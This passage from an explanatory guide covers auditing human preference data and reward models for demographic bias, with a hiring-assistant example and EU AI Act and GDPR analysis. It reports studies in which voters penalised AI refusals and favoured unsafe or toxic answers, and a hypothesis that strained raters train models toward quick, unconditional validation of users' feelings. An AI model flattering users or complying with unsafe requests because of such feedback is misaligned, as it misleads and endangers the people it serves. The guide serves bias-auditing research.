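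An analysis that ignores differences between annotators can make a chance result look significant. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared stories by different models. When the analysis resampled only the pairs of stories, GPT-5 beat GPT-4o in at least 99.9% of resamples. The result was no longer significant once the analysis also accounted for differences between annotators.

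Something similar may have happened in research on demographic differences. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed data sets of harmful language using models with terms for both annotators and items. None of the three earlier regression analyses they list had a term for annotators. In the two data sets they analysed in full, no annotator trait had a clear effect on its own, although an earlier study of one of these data sets had found such effects. They suggest the annotator term may explain the difference, but their method also pulls small or uncertain effects strongly towards zero, so it may have hidden some real ones.

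Most of the remaining effects came from the text, and a few came from combinations of annotator trait and text. In one data set, for example, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. The recruitment company should therefore also test whether women and men respond differently to particular features of an assessment, since β₁ measures only one general leaning.

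### 4. Count the labels that depend on one group

With everyone's votes, the output without a warning wins each of the 40 pairs by 21 to 19. Without the women's votes, the output with a warning wins each pair by 16 to 12, so 40 of the 100 labels flip. But because the votes are so close, removing 12 people at random would also make the output with a warning win about 20% of the time, and leave a tie 24% of the time. The company should always compare how many labels flip when it removes a group with how many flip when it removes the same number of people at random.

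Reweighting shows the effect of the women's small share of the main data. If they chose there as they did in the shared set, 47.7% of the choices on such pairs favoured no warning. Raising the women's weight from 15% to their proper 30% brings this to 52.5%, so the majority now favours no warning. Under the formula from the earlier discussion of outvoting, with β at 0.1, this change would raise how often the trained assistant leaves the warning out from 28% to 73%.

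If only one person ranked each pair in the main data, removing a group deletes labels instead of flipping them, which is another reason to have a shared set. A related measure in GRASP calculates how well the groups' most popular answers to each item agree beyond chance. It doesn't require deciding whom to remove, but it doesn't account for group sizes, so it can't show how many final labels would change.

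### 5. Find out what each group rewards

So far, the company has only tested a preference that it already suspected. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe a way to find preferences that nobody thought to look for. They first released it in October 2025, and it has three stages:

1. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, with about four active for a typical pair.
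2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it, for example as "uses emojis". Another model checks the description on 300 more pairs, and the researchers discard descriptions that don't fit.
3. A regression estimates how each feature affects an answer's chance of winning, allowing for length:

P(A beats B) = σ(α + β · feature difference + γ · length difference)

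The first two stages don't use the annotators' choices, so a company could run them before it pays anyone and check that its assessments differ in ways that matter.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven public data sets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. On LMArena, a website where users vote between models' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and voters often chose a toxic answer instead. In Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 percentage points. A company that mixes these data sets may train its model on contradictory preferences.

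The features need careful interpretation. In Meta's Community Alignment data, answers lost 34 points for emphasising environmental sustainability, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that annotators objected because the emphasis was irrelevant, as when a beginner asked how to build a website and the answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting. A model trained on these choices might still learn to avoid the subject even where it is relevant.

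Movva and colleagues also tested whether preferences in the same data differed by country, age, gender, education and politics, and they list 17 significant differences. For example, country affected how people responded to answers that promote "traditional, cautious, authority-respecting choices", while age, gender and education affected preferences between prose and bulleted lists. They published only p-values for these comparisons, so readers can't tell which group preferred what, or by how much. The group test also has no term for individual annotators, so some of the p-values may be too small.

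A separate analysis let preferences for each feature vary by annotator. Annotators differed most over prose and lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% leaned toward prose.

The method also shows that relatively few labels can do a lot of damage. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 LMArena choices in which voters had most clearly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. These came from releases of roughly 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons, before filtering. Random guessing would pick the safe answer in 25% of test cases. A reward model trained on the original data picked it in 8.9%, and one trained on the corrected data picked it in 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tasks.

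The features don't capture everything. On average, they achieved 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing, but only 30% on Anthropic's data. A feature that appears in few pairs, such as a remark about deafness, might not be among the 32, so the company should also test the features it already has reason to worry about. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) instead summarises preferences as written principles. Movva and colleagues compared it with their own method and found that 28 of its 50 principles predicted people's choices, against 43 of their 50 features. The principles tended to be more general, so they might give a company a useful overview but miss specific problems.

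### 6. Connect the findings to harms that the Act names

Article 10(2)(f) does not cover every difference between groups, such as a disagreement over bulleted lists. But if women and men both penalise career breaks, comparing the groups will show no difference. The company should therefore examine how every preference its annotators express would affect candidates, whichever group holds it.

The Act names three kinds of harm. A preference for assessments that overlook a missing forklift licence could endanger health and safety. A preference for assessments that speculate about a candidate's religion could harm fundamental rights. The warnings about career breaks could lead to unlawful discrimination, and the company can estimate how unevenly they would fall. If 40% of female applicants and 15% of male applicants have had a break, an assistant that always mentions breaks will warn employers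 about those same shares of women and men. A lawyer has to judge whether the difference is justified, but the company has a specific finding to act on under point (g).

The feedback loop in point (f) can also hide a bias from the audit. Once both assessments in nearly every pair contain the warning, it disappears from the list of features. The company should therefore compare the lists from each round, because a preference that has disappeared may have become built into the answers.

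### Could working conditions explain the difference?

Annotators may also rank differently when they are tired or distressed. If most of the women work late shifts, the effect of the shift can look like a difference between women and men. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit for this kind of problem. They hypothesize that annotators under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that quickly and unconditionally validate the user's feelings.

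They use invented figures to show how such a shift could affect training. If 20% of comparisons come from strained annotators who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer, the overall preference for that answer rises by three points, for instance from 50% to 53%. The reward gap then grows by 0.12, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a validating answer by about 3.3. Hiring more annotators under the same conditions would not remove the shift.

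The audit measures models' answers, not the annotators. It uses 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and collects at least five answers to each from every model. Software measures how early answers validate the user's feelings, how much they mirror the user's emotions, and how often they suggest professional help or refuse. The researchers require these measures to be reliable, for instance with a kappa above 0.6 against independent labels, and to vary together in the predicted way on distressing prompts. They also require the contrast between distressing and neutral prompts to differ between models by more than 0.3 standard deviations.

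Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet tried the audit on real data. They plan a pilot that compares three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B. The pilot could show that the measures work, but it could not show that human strain caused anything, because GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the newly generated comparisons in that model's training. Most public evidence of such strain comes from content moderation, not from ranking answers.

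The recruitment company could test the idea more directly on its own rankings. It could show pairs in random order and check whether people's choices change over a session or after upsetting material, allowing for changes in the model and the instructions. If women's and men's choices differ only late in a shift, the company should change the shifts before it reweights anyone's rankings.

### How an audit can mislead

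With 12 women, the margin of error around their 75% is about 25 percentage points, even if they made thousands of comparisons. The uncertainty grows when the company combines traits. If one person is the only deaf woman over 50 in the pool, no model can separate her personal taste from an effect of the combination. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) excludes most combinations with only one annotator from its analysis of tweets. The exclusion makes sense statistically, but the company should still read that person's objections. Some groups are too hard to recruit. *PLURAL* (2026), a study of value alignment across countries, had to leave Malaysia and Zimbabwe out of its human evaluation because Prolific had too few participants there.

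Running many tests creates the opposite problem, false alarms. Comparing ten groups on 30 features takes 300 tests, and about 15 of them would be significant at the 5% level even if the groups did not differ. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which makes real differences in small groups very hard to detect. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. In the DICES data, Prabhakaran and colleagues found a significant index for six groups before this correction, but only for White men after it. A company could choose a few tests in advance, based on the harms it considers likely, and check any other findings on new rankings. It should not treat a non-significant result as proof that a group is safe.

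Groups can also seem to differ because they ranked different items. Suppose everyone prefers no warning 80% of the time when a career break was short and 30% of the time when it was long. If 70% of the women's pairs involve short breaks but only 30% of the men's do, women will prefer no warning 65% of the time and men 45%, although their views are identical. The item term in a mixed-effects model can correct this only if women and men ranked some of the same pairs. The shared set guarantees this overlap but requires 4,000 extra rankings.

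### What the company has to record

Public preference data rarely allow a full audit. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, such data typically include the prompts, answers and choices, and often timestamps. Annotator identifiers are less reliable, and records of workload, breaks or earlier tasks are usually missing. Of the seven data sets that Movva and colleagues analysed, only Community Alignment had enough data on individual annotators to test personal preferences.

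| What to record | Why the audit needs it |
|---|---|
| A permanent code for each annotator, and the vendor | To calculate shares of comparisons and separate individuals from groups |
| Relevant traits, stored separately under the same code | To compare groups, within the limits of data protection law |
| The prompt, both answers and their positions on the screen | To find out what annotators reward |
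| Versions of the model and the instructions | To distinguish a change in taste from a change in the task |
| Every individual choice, including ties and the choices of annotators later removed | To recount the labels with different weights or without a group |
| How the software assigned pairs to annotators | To check whether groups ranked comparable items |
| Times, order of pairs and breaks | To look for changes during a session |

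The company has to arrange all this before the ranking starts, because it can't reliably reconstruct afterwards who made which choice. If it buys rankings without annotator codes, it can still find which features raise an output's rank and judge whether these could harm candidates. But it can't tell whether a preference came from half the annotators or from one who did a large share of the ranking.

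## Auditing reward models for demographic bias

Rankings show what a company's annotators chose, but the language model learns from the reward model's scores, which may not match those choices. A reward model can also score thousands of texts that no annotator has seen, so a company can use it to test for biases that appear too rarely in the rankings to measure.

"Demographic bias" can mean two things in a reward model. Its scores may match some groups' preferences better than others', for example by agreeing with men's choices more often than with women's. It may also give lower scores to text by or about some groups, for example to any assessment that mentions a candidate's deafness. Either can occur without the other. If all annotators marked down assessments that mention deafness, a reward model that copied them would match every group's preferences equally well and still harm deaf candidates.

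### Accuracy for each group

To find out whose preferences a reward model has learned, a company can count how often it agrees with each group:

accuracy for a group = the group's comparisons in which r(chosen) > r(rejected) / all the group's comparisons

The company should audit the reward model on comparisons that it kept out of training, preferably from people whose rankings were never used in training. Otherwise the result partly measures how well the model fits the people whose rankings trained it. *PEBS* (2026) does this with the PRISM dataset, training a reward model on the choices of 1,113 participants and testing it on those of another 278. The model gave the higher score to the answer the participant preferred in 64% of the test pairs. A bias audit needs to report this percentage for each demographic group.

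In the earlier audit of rankings, 12 women and 28 men ranked the same 100 pairs of assessments, and women made only 15% of the comparisons in the main data. Suppose the company kept the 100 pairs out of training. When one assessment in a pair includes a career-break warning, the company's reward model scores that assessment slightly higher, which matches most choices in the main data. In the other pairs, it scores the more detailed assessment higher.

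| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 40 pairs with a warning | 25% | 57% |
| Accuracy on 60 pairs that differ in detail | 83% | 82% |
| Accuracy on all 100 pairs | 60% | 72% |
| Highest possible accuracy | 80% | 72% |

The bottom row shows the accuracy a model would achieve if it always followed the group's own majority. The reward model's 72% for men is the highest any single set of scores could achieve, because men disagree among themselves. Its 60% for women is 20 points below their maximum, and on the warnings it matches women's preferences less than half the time. If it favoured assessments without a warning, its accuracy would rise to 80% for women and fall to 66% for men, so no reward model can reach the maximum for both groups.

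### Comparing rewards with survey answers

A company that knows nothing about its annotators can compare the reward model with opinion surveys instead. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, did this with seven open reward models, using PRISM and the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had put to language models. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and a formula turned the scores into shares:

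share of answer a = e^(r(a)) / sum of e^(r) over all the answers

With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Elle then compared the shares with each group's real answers on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

The match depended more on the reward model than on the group. Across all PRISM participants, it ranged from 0.732 for one model to 0.930 for another. But on the Pew questions, the order of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67 between any two models' rankings. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, while people with more extreme political views were among the worst matched. This is nearly the reverse of what Santurkar and colleagues found in language models after feedback training.

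One possible explanation is that some of these reward models hardly distinguish between survey answers. Suppose a model scores both answers to a question equally, making the shares 50/50. Its match is 0.9 with a group that splits 60/40 and 0.6 with a group that splits 90/10. It therefore appears biased toward the most evenly divided groups, even though it favors neither answer. A company that uses this test should include such a model as a baseline.

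Even a close match would not guarantee that the finished language model shares the group's opinions, because the formula corresponds to β = 1 and a weaker penalty magnifies small differences between scores. Elle also added a description of the target group to the prompt, but this did not reliably bring the scores closer to that group's answers.

### The same text in two dialects

The other kind of bias concerns how a reward model scores text by or about a group. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compared groups' average scores and found significant differences between most pairs of groups in every reward model it tested. For Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, 24 of 28 pairs differed. But averages can also differ because the texts vary in subject or quality. A paired test reduces this problem by changing only the feature of interest in a text.

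In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models this way for bias against African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the US and Canada speak. They took 1,843 prompts from a public benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer, and used software to rewrite the prompts and answers following rules for the dialect's grammar and pronunciation. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

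All 17 models picked the better answer less often in the rewritten version. The average drop was four percentage points and the largest was seven. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In the PIN example, one model scored a refusal above an answer that gave out a PIN when the text was in mainstream English, but the order reversed when the text was in the dialect. A dialect bias can therefore make a model less safe for the people who speak the dialect.

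All 17 models also scored the mainstream version of an answer higher than the dialect version (Cohen's d of 0.44 to 1.03), even when the prompt was in the dialect. The evidence is much less clear for 2,365 pairs written by people, where six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored the dialect higher, and two showed no significant difference.

The rewriting rules may explain part of the contrast. Students who spoke the dialect rated the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, so some low scores may reflect awkward text. The human-written pairs have a different weakness, because they were mostly social media posts without a prompt, and reward models normally score answers to prompts. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) also found mixed results in newer tests. Reward models scored words found only in the dialect higher than words found only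 in standard English, but penalised the dialect in full reasoning texts, depending on the task and the model.

The right score is also unclear. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language considered a chatbot less trustworthy if it used that dialect than if it used standard English. A lower score for dialect answers might therefore match what some of these speakers want, but lower accuracy on their questions would help nobody.

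### Adding or changing an identity

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put short statements such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of answers and measured two effects:

- win-rate deviation = share of answers that score higher with statement 1 than with statement 2, minus 0.5
- accuracy deviation = accuracy with statement 1 on the better answer and statement 2 on the worse one, minus accuracy with no statements

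The statements should make no difference, so both figures should be close to zero. In a reward model based on Llama 2 and trained on legal advice from Reddit, answers with "I am a woman." beat the same answers with "I am a man." about 90% of the time. Adding "I am a woman." to only the worse answer lowered the model's accuracy from 79% to about 61%.

The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Models trained on Reddit comments favoured "woman" over "man" and, less consistently, "black" over "white". Models trained on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data scored answers without any statement highest and tended to favour "white" over "black". The statements are an odd way to begin an answer, especially for a chatbot, but Kumar and colleagues use them to measure sensitivity, not to imitate normal use.

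They also tested copying each training example three times with random pairs of statements while keeping the annotators' choice unchanged. This greatly reduced the effect on accuracy with little loss of ordinary performance. Training with statements about gender also helped with statements about race. The method assumes that identity should never affect the ranking, which is not always true. For example, a candidate's deafness is relevant to how an employer should invite her to an interview, even though it doesn't affect whether she can drive a forklift safely with the right equipment.

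In other tests, a reward model has to choose between stereotyped and neutral answers. In one of Elle's examples, a Christian and a Muslim flee from an explosion, and the question is who planted the bomb. In one version the text doesn't reveal this, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. In another, the Christian has confessed. All seven reward models did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups. UltraRM, one of the most accurate models on this test, consistently favoured stereotypes on another, so a good result on one test is not enough to show that a model is unbiased.

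### A paired test for the hiring assistant

If the identity appears in the prompt instead of the answer, the company cannot directly compare scores across prompts. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that Bradley–Terry scores under different prompts need not share a scale. The company should first calculate the difference in score between two answers under each prompt, then compare those differences.

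Suppose the recruitment company prepares two versions of an application that differ only in whether the candidate is a woman or a man. The reward model scores the same two assessments for both. (All the scores are invented.)

| | Without warning | With warning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's application | 1.2 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Man's application | 2.0 | 1.8 | +0.2 |

The man's assessments score higher overall, but that alone proves nothing, because the reward model might add a constant to every score under his prompt. The last column, which such a constant would not affect, shows that the warning raises the score for the woman and lowers it for the man.

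The company then repeats the test with four more applications:

| Application | Woman's difference | Man's difference | Man's minus woman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | +0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.1 | +0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | +0.4 | +0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | −0.5 | +0.2 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.0 | +0.3 | 0.3 |

The average of the last column is 0.4 and its standard deviation is 0.22. The standard error is 0.22 / √5 ≈ 0.1, so the average is four times its standard error, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.7. Five applications are enough to show the calculation, but a real audit should use hundreds, covering different jobs and lengths of career break.

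Reinforcement learning could turn a gap of this size into a large difference in how the assistant treats the two applicants. For the first application, if β is 0.1 and the starting model writes both assessments equally often, the trained assistant would omit the warning 88% of the time for the man and 5% for the woman.

### Scoring every possible word

Paired tests find only the biases that somebody thought to test. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) searched more widely. They had ten reward models score every word in their vocabularies, which ranged from about 128,000 to 256,000 entries, as an answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. They could then examine each model's highest- and lowest-scoring words without choosing any in advance. They later used the same test to study inherited biases.

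One model ranked "homosexual" and "homosexuals" near the bottom of its list, among fragments of computer code. Another ranked "blacks" close to "killers". The researchers compared the models' scores with rankings from a website where 12,515 users had compared some 7,500 things, people and ideas in pairs. "Black people" came about 203rd in the users' ranking but 6,591st in the models' average ranking. The users were volunteers who probably did not represent any population, but that alone seems unlikely to explain so large a difference.

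These low scores may reflect a penalty on the group's name rather than a negative judgement of the group. When the researchers searched for the very short answers that one model scored lowest, "Jews" turned up both for the greatest thing ever and for the worst thing ever, so the model apparently penalised the word whatever the question was. Christian and colleagues suspect that training against harmful answers is responsible, because words for minorities often appear in the answers that annotators reject. If so, annotators who rejected abuse of a minority could have trained the model to penalise any mention of that minority.

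That could lead a hiring assistant to omit a deaf candidate's work for a deaf association from its assessment. But a one-word answer is very different from an assessment, so the company should use the word list to decide which full-length texts to test.

### When a pair differs in more than identity

Replacing one name with another can also change the candidate's apparent age, class or region. Christian and colleagues found that many reward models give common words higher scores, so a rare name may score lower than a common one for reasons unrelated to sex or ethnicity. Tests that use images have the same problem. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that race and gender predicted image reward models' scores, but the paired images it used often also differed in details such as earrings or facial hair.

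The company can check for this by also swapping names within a group, for example replacing one common Spanish woman's name with another. If that changes the result as much as replacing a woman's name with a man's, the company has not found a sex difference.

The form of the test also affects how much bias an audit finds, at least for language models that make decisions. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 between claimants. Nearly all of them split the money equally when only race or gender differed, but the gaps between groups were about three to four times as large when the claimants' circumstances differed too. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage in which only the applicant's name varied. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction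 for multiple tests. Being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic trait they measured.

A reward model that scores one text at a time cannot equalize the scores within a pair, because it never receives both texts together. Kumar and colleagues tested models that receive both answers at once, so they presented each pair in both orders to limit the effect of position. A company should also use both orders and add some less obvious pairs.

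### From the reward model to the finished model

A gap in rewards between demographic groups may not affect what users see. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, takes the scores of several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their average from each and divides by their spread. If the reward model adds one point to every answer about a man's application, that point cancels out. The penalty for moving away from the starting model also limits the gap's effect.

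But reinforcement learning can also widen a difference. Demir and colleagues report that standard training improved answers overall but increased the gap in quality between demographic groups. Their reward model also scored the same answer higher under prompts about white people and men, and the advantage was larger for answers that a language model had written for those prompts. A constant advantage would cancel out when answers to the same prompt are compared, but the extra advantage for some answers changes which ones win. The company therefore has to repeat its paired test on the finished assistant. If the product uses the reward model after launch to choose between answers, a gap in its scores can affect candidates directly.

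### Closed models and DPO

All these tests need the reward model's scores, and few developers publish their reward models. The recruitment company can test a reward model it trained itself, but not the one behind a laboratory's commercial model. With a commercial model, it can only change the applications and compare the assistant's assessments, and it can't tell from this what caused a difference. Most of the public results come from fairly small open models, so they don't show how the leading developers' reward models behave.

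With DPO, the company has to calculate the implicit reward from the two language models:

implicit reward = β · log[p_new(answer) / p_start(answer)]

Here p_start comes from the model before DPO, and only answers to the same prompt can be compared. With β at 0.1, the calculation for two assessments might look like this:

| | log p_new | log p_start | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
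| Without warning | −210 | −214 | +4 | 0.4 |
| With warning | −205 | −206 | +1 | 0.1 |

The trained model is still more likely to write the exact text with the warning than the text without it. But DPO raised the probability of the text without the warning more, so the implicit reward favours that text by 0.3. A company that looked only at the trained model's probabilities would reach the wrong conclusion about what the model learned from the rankings.

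Mire and colleagues used this comparison for the DPO models among the 17 models they studied. In their 2026 study of inherited values, Christian and colleagues also calculated implicit rewards from the differences in log-probabilities between Llama and Gemma, and found the same value biases as in ordinary reward models. Outside auditors can't use this method, because it requires the exact starting model and the probabilities of whole texts.

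### What the results prove about annotators

A biased reward model is weak evidence of biased annotators. Kumar and colleagues come closest to tracing a bias to the training data. The language models they started from leaned differently before training but similarly after training on the same Reddit data. However, they used a different kind of prompt to measure the models before training, and the preferences came from Reddit users' votes, not from paid annotators. Even if the data caused the bias, the voters may have favoured a style of comment in which people more often mention who they are, without having any view about women or men.

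Low accuracy for a group is more informative, because accuracy is measured against that group's own choices. It still doesn't show that the group was missing from the rater pool. Members of the group may have been outvoted, or the reward model may have been too small to learn what they wanted.

Article 10(2)(f) requires the company to examine its data, so a test of the reward model is indirect evidence. That evidence is much stronger if the company can connect the test result to the rankings. In the invented test, the company could look for comparisons in which annotators favoured the warning more often for women than for men, correct or reweight them, retrain the model and check whether the gap of 0.4 shrinks. A smaller gap would be good evidence that the rankings contributed to the original one, unless retraining on unchanged data reduces it as much.

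The result must also be evidence of one of the harms in the article. The unequal warnings could qualify, as could low accuracy on deaf annotators' objections. A poor match with Americans' survey answers would be weak evidence of harm to warehouse applicants in Spain.

If the company uses its reward model to rank answers for the next round of training, those rankings are AI feedback, so testing the reward model directly examines how the company produces its data.

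## Collecting annotators' personal data in order to examine bias

To find out whether deaf annotators rank assessments differently, the recruitment company has to know which of its annotators are deaf. Deafness is health data, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids companies to process such data unless an exception applies. Article 4a of the AI Act contains an exception for examining bias. Its drafters were probably thinking of the people an AI system judges, such as job applicants, and no court or authority appears to have applied it to annotators. Any reading below without a named source is therefore untested.

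### Which traits the law protects most strictly

Article 9 of the GDPR protects "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinion, health and sexual orientation. Age, sex, education and country of residence aren't among them, so the company can record them if it has one of the general legal bases in Article 6. Private companies often rely on "legitimate interests". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, lists three conditions for this basis in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026): the interest must be legitimate, the company must need the data to pursue it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. For a special category, the company needs both a basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9.

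Much of a bias audit can therefore be done without relying on Article 4a. The company can compare women with men, or people who were out of work for a long time with people who weren't. But if it also asks people why they were out of work, some will disclose health data by answering that they were ill.

Birthplace is a borderline case because the EU's Court of Justice has held that data can belong to a special category if they indirectly reveal a protected trait. A company that records birthplace as a stand-in for ethnic origin may therefore need an exception. Rankings can also reveal protected traits. Someone who compares 2,000 answers to political questions under a single identifying code has probably disclosed their politics without being asked about them.

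### What Article 4a permits

Article 4a(1) lets providers of high-risk systems "exceptionally" process special-category data, to the extent strictly necessary for the bias examination and correction that Article 10(2)(f) and (g) require. Article 4a(2) extends this permission to providers of other systems and models and to deployers, but "does not create any obligation". A laboratory may therefore examine whether its annotators' religion affects their rankings, but does not have to.

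The earlier permission, Article 10(5), covered only providers of high-risk systems. *It's complicated* (2025), an analysis of fairness under the AI Act, calls it an often overlooked case where the Act gives providers a right as well as burdens. The European Parliament and Council explain in the July amendment that biased tools outside the high-risk class can also exclude people, for example when they score applications for public permits. They also wanted to let providers prepare for Article 10 before it applies. The company can therefore use the new permission now, although its duty to examine bias only starts in December 2027.

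In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed a looser permission, which would have replaced "strictly necessary" with "necessary" for high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for the rest. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, responded in January with their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They supported the extension in principle, because undetected bias may harm more people than the data collection does. But they wanted to restore the "strictly necessary" standard and, for systems that aren't high-risk, to limit the permission to cases where the risk from bias was "sufficiently serious".

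The final text restores the strict necessity requirement in both paragraphs. It doesn't require a sufficiently serious risk, but it limits paragraph 2 to the kinds of harm listed in Article 10(2)(f). The EDPB and EDPS also stressed that data protection authorities would be the first to supervise such processing. The recruitment company may therefore have to justify the thoroughness of its bias checks to one regulator and the amount of data it collected to another.

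Technical standards may not help with this. In June 2025 Davenport said that Article 10(5) was left out of the draft standards because it was a conditional permission rather than a requirement, and because the committee had neither earlier work to build on nor the specialist knowledge. He asked how anyone could standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary", which are still in Article 4a. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported that joint guidelines by the EDPB and the Commission should cover bias detection and include concrete examples, and that the final version could be adopted by the end of 2026.

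### The six conditions

A provider that relies on Article 4a has to meet all of these conditions, on top of the GDPR's ordinary rules.

| Condition | What it could mean for a pool of annotators |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively | The company first tries tests that don't require anyone's health or religion |
| (b) Technical limits on reuse, up-to-date security, pseudonymisation | It stores the traits under codes, apart from names, and can't use them to allocate work |
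| (c) Strict control and documentation of access | A few named people can open the file, and a log records each time they do |
| (d) No transmission to, or access by, other parties | A vendor's part in the audit becomes a legal problem |
| (e) Deletion once the company has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | The company may be unable to repeat the audit |
| (f) Written reasons why the processing was strictly necessary and other data would not do | It records the exact question that each trait is needed to answer |

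Conditions (b), (c) and (f) mostly require careful administration. For example, the checklist by Punzi and colleagues includes a question about whether the logs would reveal unauthorised viewing. Reuse is a typical violation. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) gives the example of a company that later uses the sensitive data for marketing, which would violate both the AI Act and the GDPR.

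### Could the company manage without the data?

Condition (a) is hard to meet because the company can find many biases without knowing anything about its annotators. If annotators mark down every assessment that mentions deafness, the company can see this in the rankings. It can also use synthetic data, such as invented applications that differ only in whether the candidate is deaf, to test how the assistant treats deaf candidates.

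Neither test shows whether deaf annotators object to something that everyone else overlooks. Simulated deaf annotators are a poor substitute for real ones, given how badly language models imitated some groups in the experiments by Occhipinti and colleagues. The company therefore has a reasonable case for asking about deafness if it can explain why deaf applicants are at risk. It has a much weaker case for also collecting data on religion, politics and ethnic origin on the chance that they matter. It makes sense to run the tests that need no data on protected traits first, then ask only about traits that could explain a plausible harm.

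Using the traits to recruit annotators is more doubtful. Article 10(2)(g) requires measures to detect, *prevent* and mitigate bias, but Article 4a mentions only detection and correction. If an earlier audit found that the assistant marks deaf candidates down, recruiting more deaf annotators looks like correction. But a company that has no rankings yet has no bias to correct, so an authority might not accept a quota based on health data.

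Anonymised data would avoid the problem, but a small pool of annotators is hard to anonymise. In July, the EDPB published a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The law firm Hunton summarises the draft's three tests in *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* (2026): no record has a unique combination of traits, nobody can link a record to the same person in another data set, and the data allow no specific and meaningful inference. Data that fail a test need further assessment.

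The first test is easy to fail. If n annotators are spread evenly over k combinations of traits, the expected number with a combination to themselves is

unique annotators = n × (1 − 1/k)^(n − 1)

If people were spread evenly across the 80 combinations of sex, age, ethnicity and disability from the earlier example, about 24 people in a pool of 40 would have a unique combination, compared with about three in a pool of 400. Real pools are less evenly spread, so fewer people are unique, but those who are tend to belong to the minorities that the audit is meant to protect. A colleague who knows that the pool contains one deaf woman over 50 can identify her record without her name. Mondaq's *The EDPB’s Anonymisation Standard* (2026) notes that removing names is rarely enough, although the remaining risk only has to be insignificant, not zero.

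### When a vendor holds the records

Suppose a vendor recruited the 40 annotators and knows which of them are deaf, while the company has only their codes and rankings. Under condition (d), special-category data must not be "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". Article 4a doesn't define "other parties".

If the vendor collected the data for the company and on its instructions, then under the GDPR the company is the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the vendor is its processor. The GDPR's definition of a "third party" excludes processors, so the company could argue that its vendor isn't an "other party" either. An authority could reply that the drafters chose a different phrase and meant everyone except the provider. Calling the vendor a processor in the contract wouldn't settle the matter, since the EDPB wants these roles assessed case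 by case when several organisations help to build a training data set.

A vendor that keeps disability records for its own panel is itself a controller. It is neither a provider nor a deployer, so Article 4a gives it no permission, and it would probably need the annotators' explicit consent. It is also unclear whether the vendor could pass the records on. The company could argue that condition (d) only stops data from leaving the provider, but "by other parties" can also be read as applying to all three verbs, and the condition would then rule out a transfer by the vendor too.

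A company that receives only coded data might not need to rely on Article 4a. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* (2026) applies this to clinical trials. A hospital that keeps the list of patients' names may be able to send a sponsor coded records that are anonymous from the sponsor's point of view. A vendor could likewise keep the annotators' names and send the company only their codes and traits. If the company had no realistic way to identify anyone, it wouldn't be processing personal data and wouldn't need the exception.

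This works only if the vendor is independent, because a controller can usually order its processor to hand over the names and so has a realistic way to identify people. Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026) explains a related rule in the EDPB's draft, under which a processor has to treat data as personal whenever the controller can identify someone. Making the vendor a processor therefore helps the company with condition (d) but makes it very hard to call the data anonymous. An independent vendor makes anonymity easier to argue but condition (d) harder to meet, and the small pool may still make people identifiable.

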